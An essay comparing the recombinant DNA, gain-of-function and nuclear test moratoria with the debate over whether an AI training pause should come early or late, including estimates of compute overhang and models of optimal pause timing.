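# What the Asilomar, gain-of-function and nuclear-test moratoria suggest about when to pause AI

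## Three moratoria and the dispute over when to pause AI

Scientists and governments have used moratoria, or temporary halts, to gain time to work out how dangerous a technology was. Some researchers and campaigners now want one for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about when it should begin. Some want a pause before dangerous AI systems exist, while others would wait until such systems are close. Critics warn that progress held back during a pause would then arrive in a jump. Three earlier moratoria are relevant to this dispute. Biologists put off certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974–75, the United States stopped funding some virus research in 2014–17, and three nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958–61. In each case the work later resumed.

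*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) defines a moratorium as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". The word comes from Roman law, where an emperor could let debtors defer payment. Unlike a ban, a moratorium is meant to end, even if nobody has specified what will end it. Afterwards, the activity may resume as before, resume under new rules, or stop permanently.

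Anyone who sets up a moratorium must decide what work it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and what will end it (its exit condition). An exit condition can be a date, a measurable event or a vote. *We're Not Ready* proposes that an AI pause should end once it is clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and that developers should stop again before going beyond that point. Under this plan, the pauses could add up to decades.

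A moratorium can be hard to distinguish from a ban in practice. According to Herzog and Parson, the US health department lifted a moratorium on funding embryo research in 1975, provided an ethics board reviewed each proposal. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so research funding stayed frozen even though the moratorium had formally ended.

### The three halts

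Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that biologists have joined in the laboratory. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Compliance was voluntary and, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, universal. In February 1975, an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues kept a few experiments on the deferred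 list, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The 2014 pause covered gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that researchers expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) said that it would release no new money for such projects until it had adopted a new policy on them, and it encouraged researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Officials hoped to complete the policy process in under a year, but it took more than three. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, ended the pause on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), once the health department had issued a framework for deciding which projects to fund.

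At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom then observed a moratorium while they negotiated a treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it carried out 31 tests over the next three months. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

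### The dispute about timing

Most proposals for an AI pause concern training, the stage at which a developer produces a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. A common proposal would forbid training that exceeds some amount of calculation, known as training compute. A pause is early if it begins before the feared capability or harm exists, and late if it begins when either exists or is close.

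In *ai pause the case for asap*, Katja Grace argues for an early pause, but first lists the reasons people give her for waiting. They say that pausing at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to help them. Society may be willing to pause for only a limited time, perhaps a few months, and it would be a waste to use that time now. If a pause came and no danger appeared, the public might turn against AI safety altogether. They also say that current models are not dangerous yet.

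Grace doubts all of this. She argues that nobody can stop an industry at a precise second, so a pause timed for the last moment will come too late. She also thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, because it would build the machinery for pausing and show people that pausing is possible. Some present models already seem somewhat dangerous to her, and she thinks that by the time anyone is confident of the danger, it will be very late to begin. A commenter on her post, who prefers to wait more than a year, replies that most of the machinery, such as plans for verifying a pause, could exist without a pause, and that the real obstacle is how few people expect AI to become dangerous soon.

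Much of this depends on whether pausing once makes people more or less willing to pause again. The historical cases loosely fit Grace's view that it makes them more willing. Virologists had halted work on one influenza strain for about a year before the government imposed its funding pause, and the nuclear powers signed a partial test-ban treaty in 1963, two years after their moratorium collapsed. But the order of events does not show that the earlier halts helped bring about the later ones. The Cuban missile crisis fell between the moratorium's collapse and the treaty, and the JFK Library credits it with pushing both leaders back towards talks.

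The overhang objection applies to both early and late pauses. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander notes that AI improves through both cleverer methods and better hardware. If both keep improving while a pause holds back training, developers could build something far beyond the last model as soon as the pause ends. The overhang is the gap between what they could build at once and what they have built. Alexander also reports a more mundane doubt about the open letter that called for a six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would have little benefit and cause little rush when it ended.

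### Three questions for each case

Applying the historical cases to this dispute requires knowing when each halt began relative to the danger, how it ended, and how fast the work resumed.

How each moratorium ended shows whether the participants got what they had paused for. The recombinant DNA signatories wanted the hazards evaluated, or methods developed to contain them, and asked for an international meeting early the next year. The meeting took place on time, but biologists there were still largely guessing about the hazards. The gain-of-function pause also ended when its stated condition was met, more than two years late. The nuclear powers were negotiating a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed testing before they had one. Of the three endings, only this one put the other side under immediate pressure to follow.

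The speed at which research resumed after past moratoria is evidence for or against the overhang objection. Suppose a field runs ten experiments a year and stops for two years. If it then returns to ten a year, the halt has delayed everything by two years. If it runs twenty a year for two years before returning to ten, it has made up the whole loss. This is catch-up growth, meaning progress that is faster than before the halt and closes the gap to the old trend. Laboratories might also spend the halt preparing twenty experiments, then run them all in the first month after it ends. Such experiments are pent-up work, meaning work that people would have done during the halt and can start as soon as it ends. The overhang objection predicts something like this burst, which of the three patterns leaves regulators and safety researchers the least time to react.

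### Why a danger needs two dates

Judging whether a halt came early or late requires two dates. The first is when the feared capability existed, meaning that somebody could splice the gene, enhance the virus or set off the bomb. The second is when harm could follow, which may require something more, such as an escape from the laboratory. A halt that falls between these dates is late relative to the capability but early relative to the harm.

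Recombinant DNA is the clearest example. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. It would have been the first experiment of its kind (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*), so the concern arose before anyone had the capability. Berg held off. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and shown that it worked. When the call for a moratorium appeared in July 1974, the basic technique was about a year old, and several groups were planning to extend it to viruses and animals.

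The date of possible harm is much harder to fix. The 1974 signatories wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Not everyone shared it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at a conference in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained about the burden safety precautions would place on cancer research and said that scientists who believed in their mission should accept some risk. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. A cautious biologist in 1974 could therefore have judged that the halt came just before a possible outbreak, while a historian would know that the feared harm never occurred.

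Both datings are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. The fair way to judge a decision about whether to pause is by the date people could have estimated at the time, since they couldn't know more than that. Whether the pause proved worthwhile depends on what they learned afterwards. Hindsight can also mislead, because precautions may be the reason no harm appeared. That seems unlikely for recombinant DNA, since NIH began loosening its safety guidelines within months of issuing them, and Herzog and Parson count millions of experiments since then without a hazardous incident.

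With gain-of-function research, the capability came first. Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two groups had made headlines in 2012 by enabling the H5N1 bird flu virus to pass between ferrets through the air, which prompted the virologists' own year-long halt. By 2014, the estimate of harm had changed. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the pause to a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. These made an accidental release look more likely, although NIH did not mention any escape of an enhanced virus.

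Whether the halt to nuclear tests came early or late depends on which danger is considered. It was late by either date for radioactive fallout, because the three powers had set off hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere during the 1950s, though some of the evidence that alarmed the public, radioactive deposits in American wheat and milk, turned up in 1959, after the halt had begun. John F. Kennedy had favoured a test ban since 1956 because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The halt was early for that danger, since most of those countries could not yet build the weapons.

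The same ambiguity applies to AI. Two people who agree on every fact about today's models can still disagree about whether a pause now would be early, if one counts from the first worrying capability and the other from the first serious harm.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The theory of overhang explains how AI capabilities could jump after a pause and what the size of the jump would depend on, such as how fast hardware improves during the pause. It cannot establish that developers would behave as it assumes. Historical records are better evidence of how people behave. Letters, announcements and official notices from past moratoria show when events happened and what people feared before anyone knew the outcome. They don't show what would have happened without the moratoria.

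Counts of tests, grants or papers before and after a moratorium are the most direct evidence of whether the work came back in a rush. The Soviet Union's 31 nuclear tests in three months mean little without knowing how often it tested before the halt. Counts also cannot separate work that the moratorium delayed from work done for new reasons. In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening war over Berlin, and he might have wanted a large test series even without a moratorium.

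Few studies look for patterns across cases. Herzog and Parson found that most earlier scholarship described a single moratorium and that no study had drawn on more than two. Their study covers twelve, including all three halts above. They chose only moratoria that had been put into effect, which suits their purpose but leaves out all failed calls for a halt, so their sample cannot show whether early calls fail more often than late ones. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between rival great powers, uses three cases and judges the 1958–61 moratorium partially successful and then a failure. That verdict concerns cooperation between rivals and leaves the question of timing mostly open.

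The evidence closest in subject comes from AI companies, some of which paused parts of their own work in 2026. These pauses can show whether a developer is able to stop when it says it will, and what it does when it restarts. But they were brief and self-imposed, and a pause of weeks at one firm gives little idea of what would build up during a pause of years across the industry.

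## The theory that a pause stores up a later jump in capability

The overhang objection is mainly about how fast AI capability would grow after a pause. If governments stopped developers from training more capable models for two years, chips would keep getting faster, data centres would keep opening, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each calculation. Developers could use all of this in their next models as soon as the pause ended. Capability may then rise very quickly to the level it would have reached without the pause, though not beyond it. That would leave safety researchers less time with each generation of models and everyone else less time to adapt.

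The objection assumes that inputs keep improving while training stops, that the halt ends all at once, and that developers can then afford to use everything that has built up. Not every proposed pause would end all at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global halt that would end only when people had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Some work, such as narrow AI systems for biology and medicine, would continue throughout, and the list of permitted activities would grow as understanding improved. If the halt were lifted in steps, developers would gain use of the stored inputs gradually. Opponents of a pause had already argued in 2023 that even a phased ending would give developers new hardware faster than they would have received it without a pause.

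### How much a pause would store

The size of the overhang is easiest to express in effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation with the quality of the software. If better software lets a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the calculation, every chip is worth ten times what it was. The factor by which effective compute grows during a pause is

stored factor = (g₁ × g₂ × …)^T

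where each g is the number by which one continuing input multiplies in a year, and T is the length of the pause in years. An input that stops has a g of 1.

There are two reasonable growth rates for hardware. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. The higher rate suits a pause in which companies keep buying ever more chips, perhaps to serve customers with their existing models. The lower rate is better if their spending on chips stays flat.

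Software progress is much harder to measure. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Older research described by CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, found that the requirement halved roughly every eight months, a slower rate of nearly threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025, based on the most efficient model so far at each level of capability.

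The table below uses Epoch's guess that software improves tenfold a year. Its last column converts each year's stored-up gain into months of ordinary progress. Without a pause, training compute grows fivefold a year by Epoch's figures, so compute and software together give a 50-fold gain each year. At that rate, a 25-fold gain takes about ten months.

| Inputs that continue during the pause | Stored in one year | Stored in two years | Ordinary progress stored per year of pause |
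|---|---|---|---|
| Software, and growing chip sales | 25× | 625× | 9.9 months |
| Software, and better chips on a flat budget | 15× | 222× | 8.3 months |
| Software only | 10× | 100× | 7.1 months |
| Growing chip sales only | 2.5× | 6.25× | 2.8 months |
| Better chips on a flat budget only | 1.5× | 2.2× | 1.2 months |

If a one-year pause stops only training, it sets capabilities back by about two months once developers have used the improvements they stored up, and ten months of progress arrive at once. If the pause also stops software research, the setback is more than nine months and the jump is less than three. Doubling the length of a pause squares the stored factor, but developers can still recover the same share of the lost progress at once.

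If both inputs continue, Epoch's range of 2 to 50 for software gives a one-year factor of 5 to 125 and a two-year factor of 25 to more than 15,000. The months of stored progress vary much less, from about eight to about ten and a half, because faster software progress also speeds up ordinary progress.

In the formula, software improves regardless of whether training runs grow, which may be wrong. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress comes from a few old ideas that work better at larger scales. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. If most software progress is like this, it would slow when training runs stopped growing, and a tenfold rate would be too high during a pause. Better training data probably explains much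 of the rest, though, and developers could keep improving data under a cap on training compute. Epoch also notes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

A pause could also slow chip growth, because investors might stop paying for data centres whose owners could no longer train new models in them. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies could spend much of a short pause finishing sites they had already begun. Epoch projects that one of these, Meta's Hyperion, will have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest known data centre by January 2028. The assumption of continued chip growth therefore looks fairly safe for a pause of a year or so, but becomes less safe as the pause gets longer.

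### The case for waiting until dangerous AI is close

The main argument for a late pause is that safety researchers learn most from systems similar to the ones they fear. Opponents of a pause made this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. They pointed out that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had no general-purpose systems to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In their view, years of mostly theoretical work achieved little, and a pause would recreate those conditions by limiting researchers to GPT-4 or weaker models.

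The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a fuller version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He divides the future at the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes technically ready to deploy. Before then, researchers can study only its precursors, so he expects moderate safety progress. Afterwards, they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and supposes that it lasts weeks to months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. After that, the returns diminish. In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists. In some, the best policy also includes speeding up development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

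The reasoning is visible in his simplest model. People now alive die at a rate m₀ per year without AGI and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful launch. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. Expected years of life are greatest if the launch takes place when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400 because he assumes that AGI would bring rejuvenating medicine. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research halves it every year, the best time to launch under the formula is after nearly four years, when the risk has fallen to about 3.4 percent. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time is after about nine years, at a risk of 19 percent. If it removes only a hundredth each year, waiting is not worthwhile. Because the value of delay depends on how quickly research reduces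 the risk, Bostrom would place a pause where he expects research to be most productive.

A 19 percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable in the model because it counts only the interests of people now alive. On the same assumptions, launching at once would be better than never launching if the risk of extinction were below about 97 percent. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the online version of his paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only these people is the correct moral stance. The paper also cites his earlier finding that, if future generations count too, very long delays can be best when they reduce the risk.

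His case for a late pause over an early one depends less on these values than on the safety windfall, which is a plausible guess. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes at any stage, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. If Amodei is right, the 2023 objection is now weaker, because a pause would leave researchers with much better systems than GPT-4. But the same trend is a reason to expect still better research later.

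The other argument for waiting is that the public will tolerate only so much pausing. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and then refuse a later one that mattered more. Katja Grace replies in *AI pause* that a first pause makes a second easier. She also writes that the public largely hates AI but feels powerless, and that people would become more active if they saw institutions change the course of the technology. Commenters used the covid pandemic to test her general claim that doing something once makes it easier to do again. One doubted that countries were any less prepared than in 2020, and thought people would respond to the particular dangers of the next disease instead of ignoring it because covid had been "fine". Covid is limited evidence about an AI pause, because the restrictions caused large, visible hardship for almost everyone and a halt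 to training might not.

I think the best reply to this is that a late pause has to begin when stopping is hardest. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that human-level AI would be worth so much money that developers would be strongly tempted to keep going.

 

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he says that nobody can currently tell who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A pause that short might cover the windfall but not the productive year after it.

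A late pause also leaves a more dangerous model in use while the pause lasts. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which grows with every month at a given level of capability, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes only the danger of advancing. Developers who pause once they have a nearly dangerous model have already run the risks of building it, and it could still cause harm during the pause.

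### The case for pausing while AI is still weak

An early pause may store up a jump of the same factor as a late one, but the jump starts from a lower level. Suppose a model that could cause a catastrophe needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the best current model. If a one-year pause stores up a 25-fold jump, developers will still be a factor of 40 short after the jump. If the dangerous model needs only 10 times the compute, the same jump goes past it.

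This is right about the first models after the pause, but developers will still have the stored chips when the field reaches dangerous models. Gan's equations can show how much this matters. The paper models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates would take 18 months at full speed. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast, and more capable models also speed up the work.

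The next table shows what those equations imply for a 12-month pause at two different times, assuming that compute keeps growing, capability stays constant during the pause, and the developer then returns to its usual split of compute between research and customers. The final stretch is the progress that a developer at full speed would make in its last six months.

| | End of the period | Length of the final stretch |
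|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 18 | 6.0 months |
| Pause from month 0 to month 12 | Month 23.2 | 4.2 months |
| Pause from month 12 to month 24 | Month 27.3 | 3.3 months |

Both pauses make the final stretch faster, especially the late one. But the late pause also delays the end by about nine months, compared with five for the early one, because developers have less time left to catch up. People who mainly fear a rush through the most dangerous models therefore have a reason to prefer the early pause, though a weaker one than the example with the factor of 1,000 suggests. The late pause's longer delay is a reason to prefer it for those who mainly want more time before the end.

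Regulators could also prevent the rush. Gan points out that after a year's pause a developer could follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because compute would have quadrupled. The rest could go to safety research. In the scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and assume that safety research is productive enough for the policy to meet its limits. An overhang becomes a jump only if developers may use the extra compute to advance capability, so preventing the jump requires a regulator who can still restrict them after the pause ends.

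In Gan's model, safety lessons that researchers learn early protect every later AI system, which favours starting soon. The advantage shrinks if early research is less productive, or if its lessons stop applying to newer systems. Bostrom's windfall depends on the same unmeasured quantity, the value of early research to later systems, but in the opposite direction.

A more practical reason to pause early is financial, because each year of waiting adds companies, investors and customers with something to lose from a halt. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In that sense, a pause would have cost less in 2023 than it would now.

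But public concern may also be growing. The commenter on *AI pause* who preferred to wait thought the main obstacle was disbelief that AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that this disbelief was weakening rapidly. Waiting makes a pause easier if concern grows faster than the money at stake, and harder if it grows more slowly. Neither side offers a measurement that would show which is happening.

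Too little concern about AI's risks can also produce a bad pause. *We're Not Ready* warns that calling for a halt now might lead to a partial one, with rules in some countries and not others. The countries that stopped would accumulate an overhang while the rest kept building, and pressure to end the halt would grow as rivals caught up. The post still argues that training even slightly larger models adds to the risk, partly because someone could steal a model and later improvements could make it more dangerous.

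An early pause is also likely to need to last longer, since it begins with more left to learn, and a pause becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when a mutual pause begins. After both sides have complied for 24 months, it needs only 5.7 months, because compute has kept growing. Inspectors would then have about half as long to detect a violation and respond. Doubling the assumed length of the full-speed period barely changes the result. The overhang is therefore a danger to a treaty during the pause as well as after it.

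### The search for overhang in other technologies

If halts usually store up jumps in capability, the history of technology should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his summary was "No". He used several hundred graphs from two collections. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record the cost of a technology and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation has 21 case studies, most of which follow records such as the highest speed or the largest structure.

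He was looking for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to come from outside the technology, such as from a war or a law, and the rapid growth had to come from inputs that had improved during the pause. These conditions exclude some technologies whose graphs have the right shape. Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as one design reached its limits and another replaced it.

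The land speed record was the closest match to the theory. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes. Somebody set a new record in 1947, but significant progress did not resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engines had improved greatly, as aircraft makers had developed the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily obtain until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still did not quite return to its 1920–40 trend, and another pause soon began. After an earlier pause, the record had risen at its old rate without catching up.

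Heninger also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so production should have become cheaper. He could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. People drank less afterwards than they had before, which does not suggest that costs fell suddenly, though many other things affect how much people drink.

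He offers several explanations for the lack of examples, and calls them speculative. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has weakened. When a ban does end, some restrictions usually remain. A ban also discourages investors, who can move their money quickly, and skilled workers, who are slow to come back. If the halted technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly. Fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for some specialised chips.

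How well these explanations apply to AI depends on the kind of pause. According to Gan, one option the AI Futures Project lists is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, with all compute going to customers. Companies would keep their revenue and much of their staff, and would still want more chips, which would weaken the explanations about investors, workers and demand. The explanation about politics would still apply, but it shouldn't reassure people who want a temporary pause, because it relies on the pause becoming permanent.

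Heninger's own comparison is with nuclear power. Reactors became steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, to about their 1960s level. Heninger calculates that extending the old trend to the present would give roughly a millionfold fall, which nobody predicts. A commenter replied that nuclear power does have an overhang, because better reactor designs exist that nobody has built. On this view, looser rules would bring slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, then faster catch-up growth, but not the sudden jump that people worry about with AI.

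Other commenters thought the search could not show much, because outside halts to important technologies are so rare. This is a serious weakness. Heninger says that many of his graphs lacked a clear trend and that many pauses led to similar or slower growth, but he does not say how many of the pauses had an outside cause. If only a handful of the several hundred graphs contained an outside halt, then one partial match among them is weak evidence that overhang is uncommon. One reader also argued that there are examples of overhang within AI, since new hardware has often let researchers quickly beat existing records with methods they could not run before.

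The most interesting suggestion was the naval treaties between the world wars. The United States built few large warships under the treaties, then expanded its fleet enormously during the Second World War, with much better carrier aircraft. Heninger found something like an overhang in total tonnage figures for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the figures were unreliable, with some wrong by a factor of ten. He also doubted their relevance, since the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. As another commenter said, a war with Japan would have led the United States to build many ships with or without the treaties.

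Heninger concluded that overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His evidence gives more reason to doubt the theory than to accept that forecast. It also leaves out much of what matters for moratoria, because he looked mainly at cost and performance, which would not reveal a burst of postponed activity after a halt. For instance, he did not count nuclear tests, although the Soviet Union carried out a rapid series of them after ending the 1958–61 moratorium.

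He does discuss recombinant DNA as a case in which restrictions outlasted the halt, but he wrongly says that the National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. The halt was voluntary and covered only two types of experiment. His point about lasting restrictions still holds, because biologists worked under stricter rules after Asilomar than before the halt. But a halt that left most of the field free to continue would store up much less work than a total ban, so if the halted work resumed in 1975 without a jump in capability, that would be weak evidence of what follows a complete stop.

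## The historical record of the recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had stopped some of its own experiments more than two years before the moratorium began. Researchers first copied recombinant DNA in a living cell between these two pauses, so the record includes both an early and a late pause.

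### One laboratory stops and others carry on

In October 1971 David Jackson, a researcher in Berg's laboratory, joined DNA from SV40, the tumour virus that had alarmed Robert Pollack that summer, to a ring of bacterial DNA. The laboratory published the result in 1972. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, it was the first molecule to combine DNA from two unrelated species. Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry new genes into mammalian cells, while his student Janet Mertz wanted to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*. That winter Berg suspended the work, and nobody in the laboratory put the new molecule into a cell. Berg later wrote that he meant to wait until he could be sure there was no risk, a condition that hardly any experiment with a virus could meet.

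The laboratory went on making such molecules. In the spring of 1972, Mertz and a colleague found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick together, which makes it easy to join pieces from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes Berg as saying that a high school class could now do what had been a job for a few specialists. Mertz used the method that June to join SV40 and bacterial DNA again. When somebody at a meeting in August asked whether she had put the molecules into *E. coli*, she replied that she had destroyed them.

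Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then applied the method to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main DNA. In March 1973 they joined plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance and got *E. coli* to copy the result. Boyer announced this in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, although Cohen had wanted to keep it quiet until they published. Scientists there discussed the hazards that evening and voted overwhelmingly the next morning to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. A smaller majority voted to make the request public. The co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter, which *Science* published in September. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and they asked for an expert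 panel but not for a halt to the research.

By October John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*, which nobody had done with an animal's genes before. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it was unlikely to raise safety objections, and Berg learned of the experiment only after it had worked. Other biologists were asking for plasmids, and some planned the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. On 17 April 1974 he convened a panel for the Academy at MIT, and its members quickly agreed to ask for a halt.

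Berg's laboratory kept to his early halt, but he could not make others do the same. The halt even gave Cohen and Boyer an opportunity to copy genes from bacteria while Stanford's virus researchers held back. No one did the feared experiment for more than two years, but in that time the method spread from Berg's group to laboratories that had not promised to hold back.

### What the letter covered

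*Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They treated some experiments very differently from others.

| Experiment | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Making plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance it did not already have | Defer |
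| Making plasmids that combine resistance to useful antibiotics, unless the combination already exists in nature | Defer |
| Joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA that copies itself | Defer |
| Joining other animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh the plan carefully |
| Other recombinant DNA work, such as joining harmless bacterial genes | No halt |

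The panel asked for care in experiments with animal DNA because many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that also occur in tumour viruses. It considered deferring these experiments too, but settled for a warning. It kept the list of deferred experiments short partly because scientists might have rejected a longer one. Grace counts three types of delayed experiment, but the signatories asked only for care with the third. Morrow's frog experiment could therefore have gone ahead during the halt, as could an attempt to copy the insulin gene. The halt did not cover the most obvious commercial uses of the method.

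The signatories also loosened their condition for ending the moratorium within the letter. They first required better evaluation or containment of the hazards, but in the last paragraph they asked only for "attempts" at evaluation and "some resolution" of the open questions. The second condition was much easier to meet by the following spring.

Nobody could enforce the moratorium, and the panel member David Baltimore doubted that such a small group could stop a field. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled widespread dismay among scientists. The histories agree that everyone still complied, although no inspectors checked. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thinks made a voluntary agreement easier. Biologists also had to give up little, and only for a short time, which must have helped.

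### How near the danger was

Berg's laboratory had first made molecules containing SV40 almost three years before the letter appeared, and had already worked out how to put plasmids into *E. coli*. Biologists could therefore have made the bacterium that Pollack feared, and the requests for plasmids suggest that someone might soon have tried. A related danger already existed. Grace mentions a virus that combined SV40 with an adenovirus, which causes respiratory disease in people, and says that the person keeping it was wondering what to do with it.

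Berg later said that the panel members believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Mertz had abandoned her project on similar grounds, telling herself that even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of disaster was too much responsibility. The danger looked even smaller when biologists later learned that bacteria and other cells take up foreign DNA in nature all the time.

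Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1974. Grace found no strong evidence of a near miss, and no strong argument for safety that people ought to have seen in advance. But at least one biologist, Bernard Davis of Harvard, made a good argument at the time. He wrote to Berg in September 1974 that new combinations of genes arise constantly in nature, including in the human gut, and that if the laboratory versions had any advantage over ordinary bacteria, they would already be common. Davis was broadly right, though his colleagues had little data to check his argument.

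Grace, who has since argued for an early AI pause, also looked for signs that people at Asilomar were preparing for dangers fifteen years or more away. She found almost none. Baltimore told her that they spent little time on dangers more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered discussion of gene therapy and of crops that would need no fertiliser, but as distant benefits rather than risks. The participants did warn of trouble from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but such use was not far off, since recombinant insulin entered clinical trials in 1980. They also expected the risks to look smaller as evidence accumulated, so they had little reason to plan decades ahead.

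Some of this evidence comes from people recalling events forty years later, but the conference's own documents are consistent with it. Each of the conference's safety grades covered at least some experiments that biologists could already do. The moratorium is therefore a poor precedent for acting many years before a danger arises.

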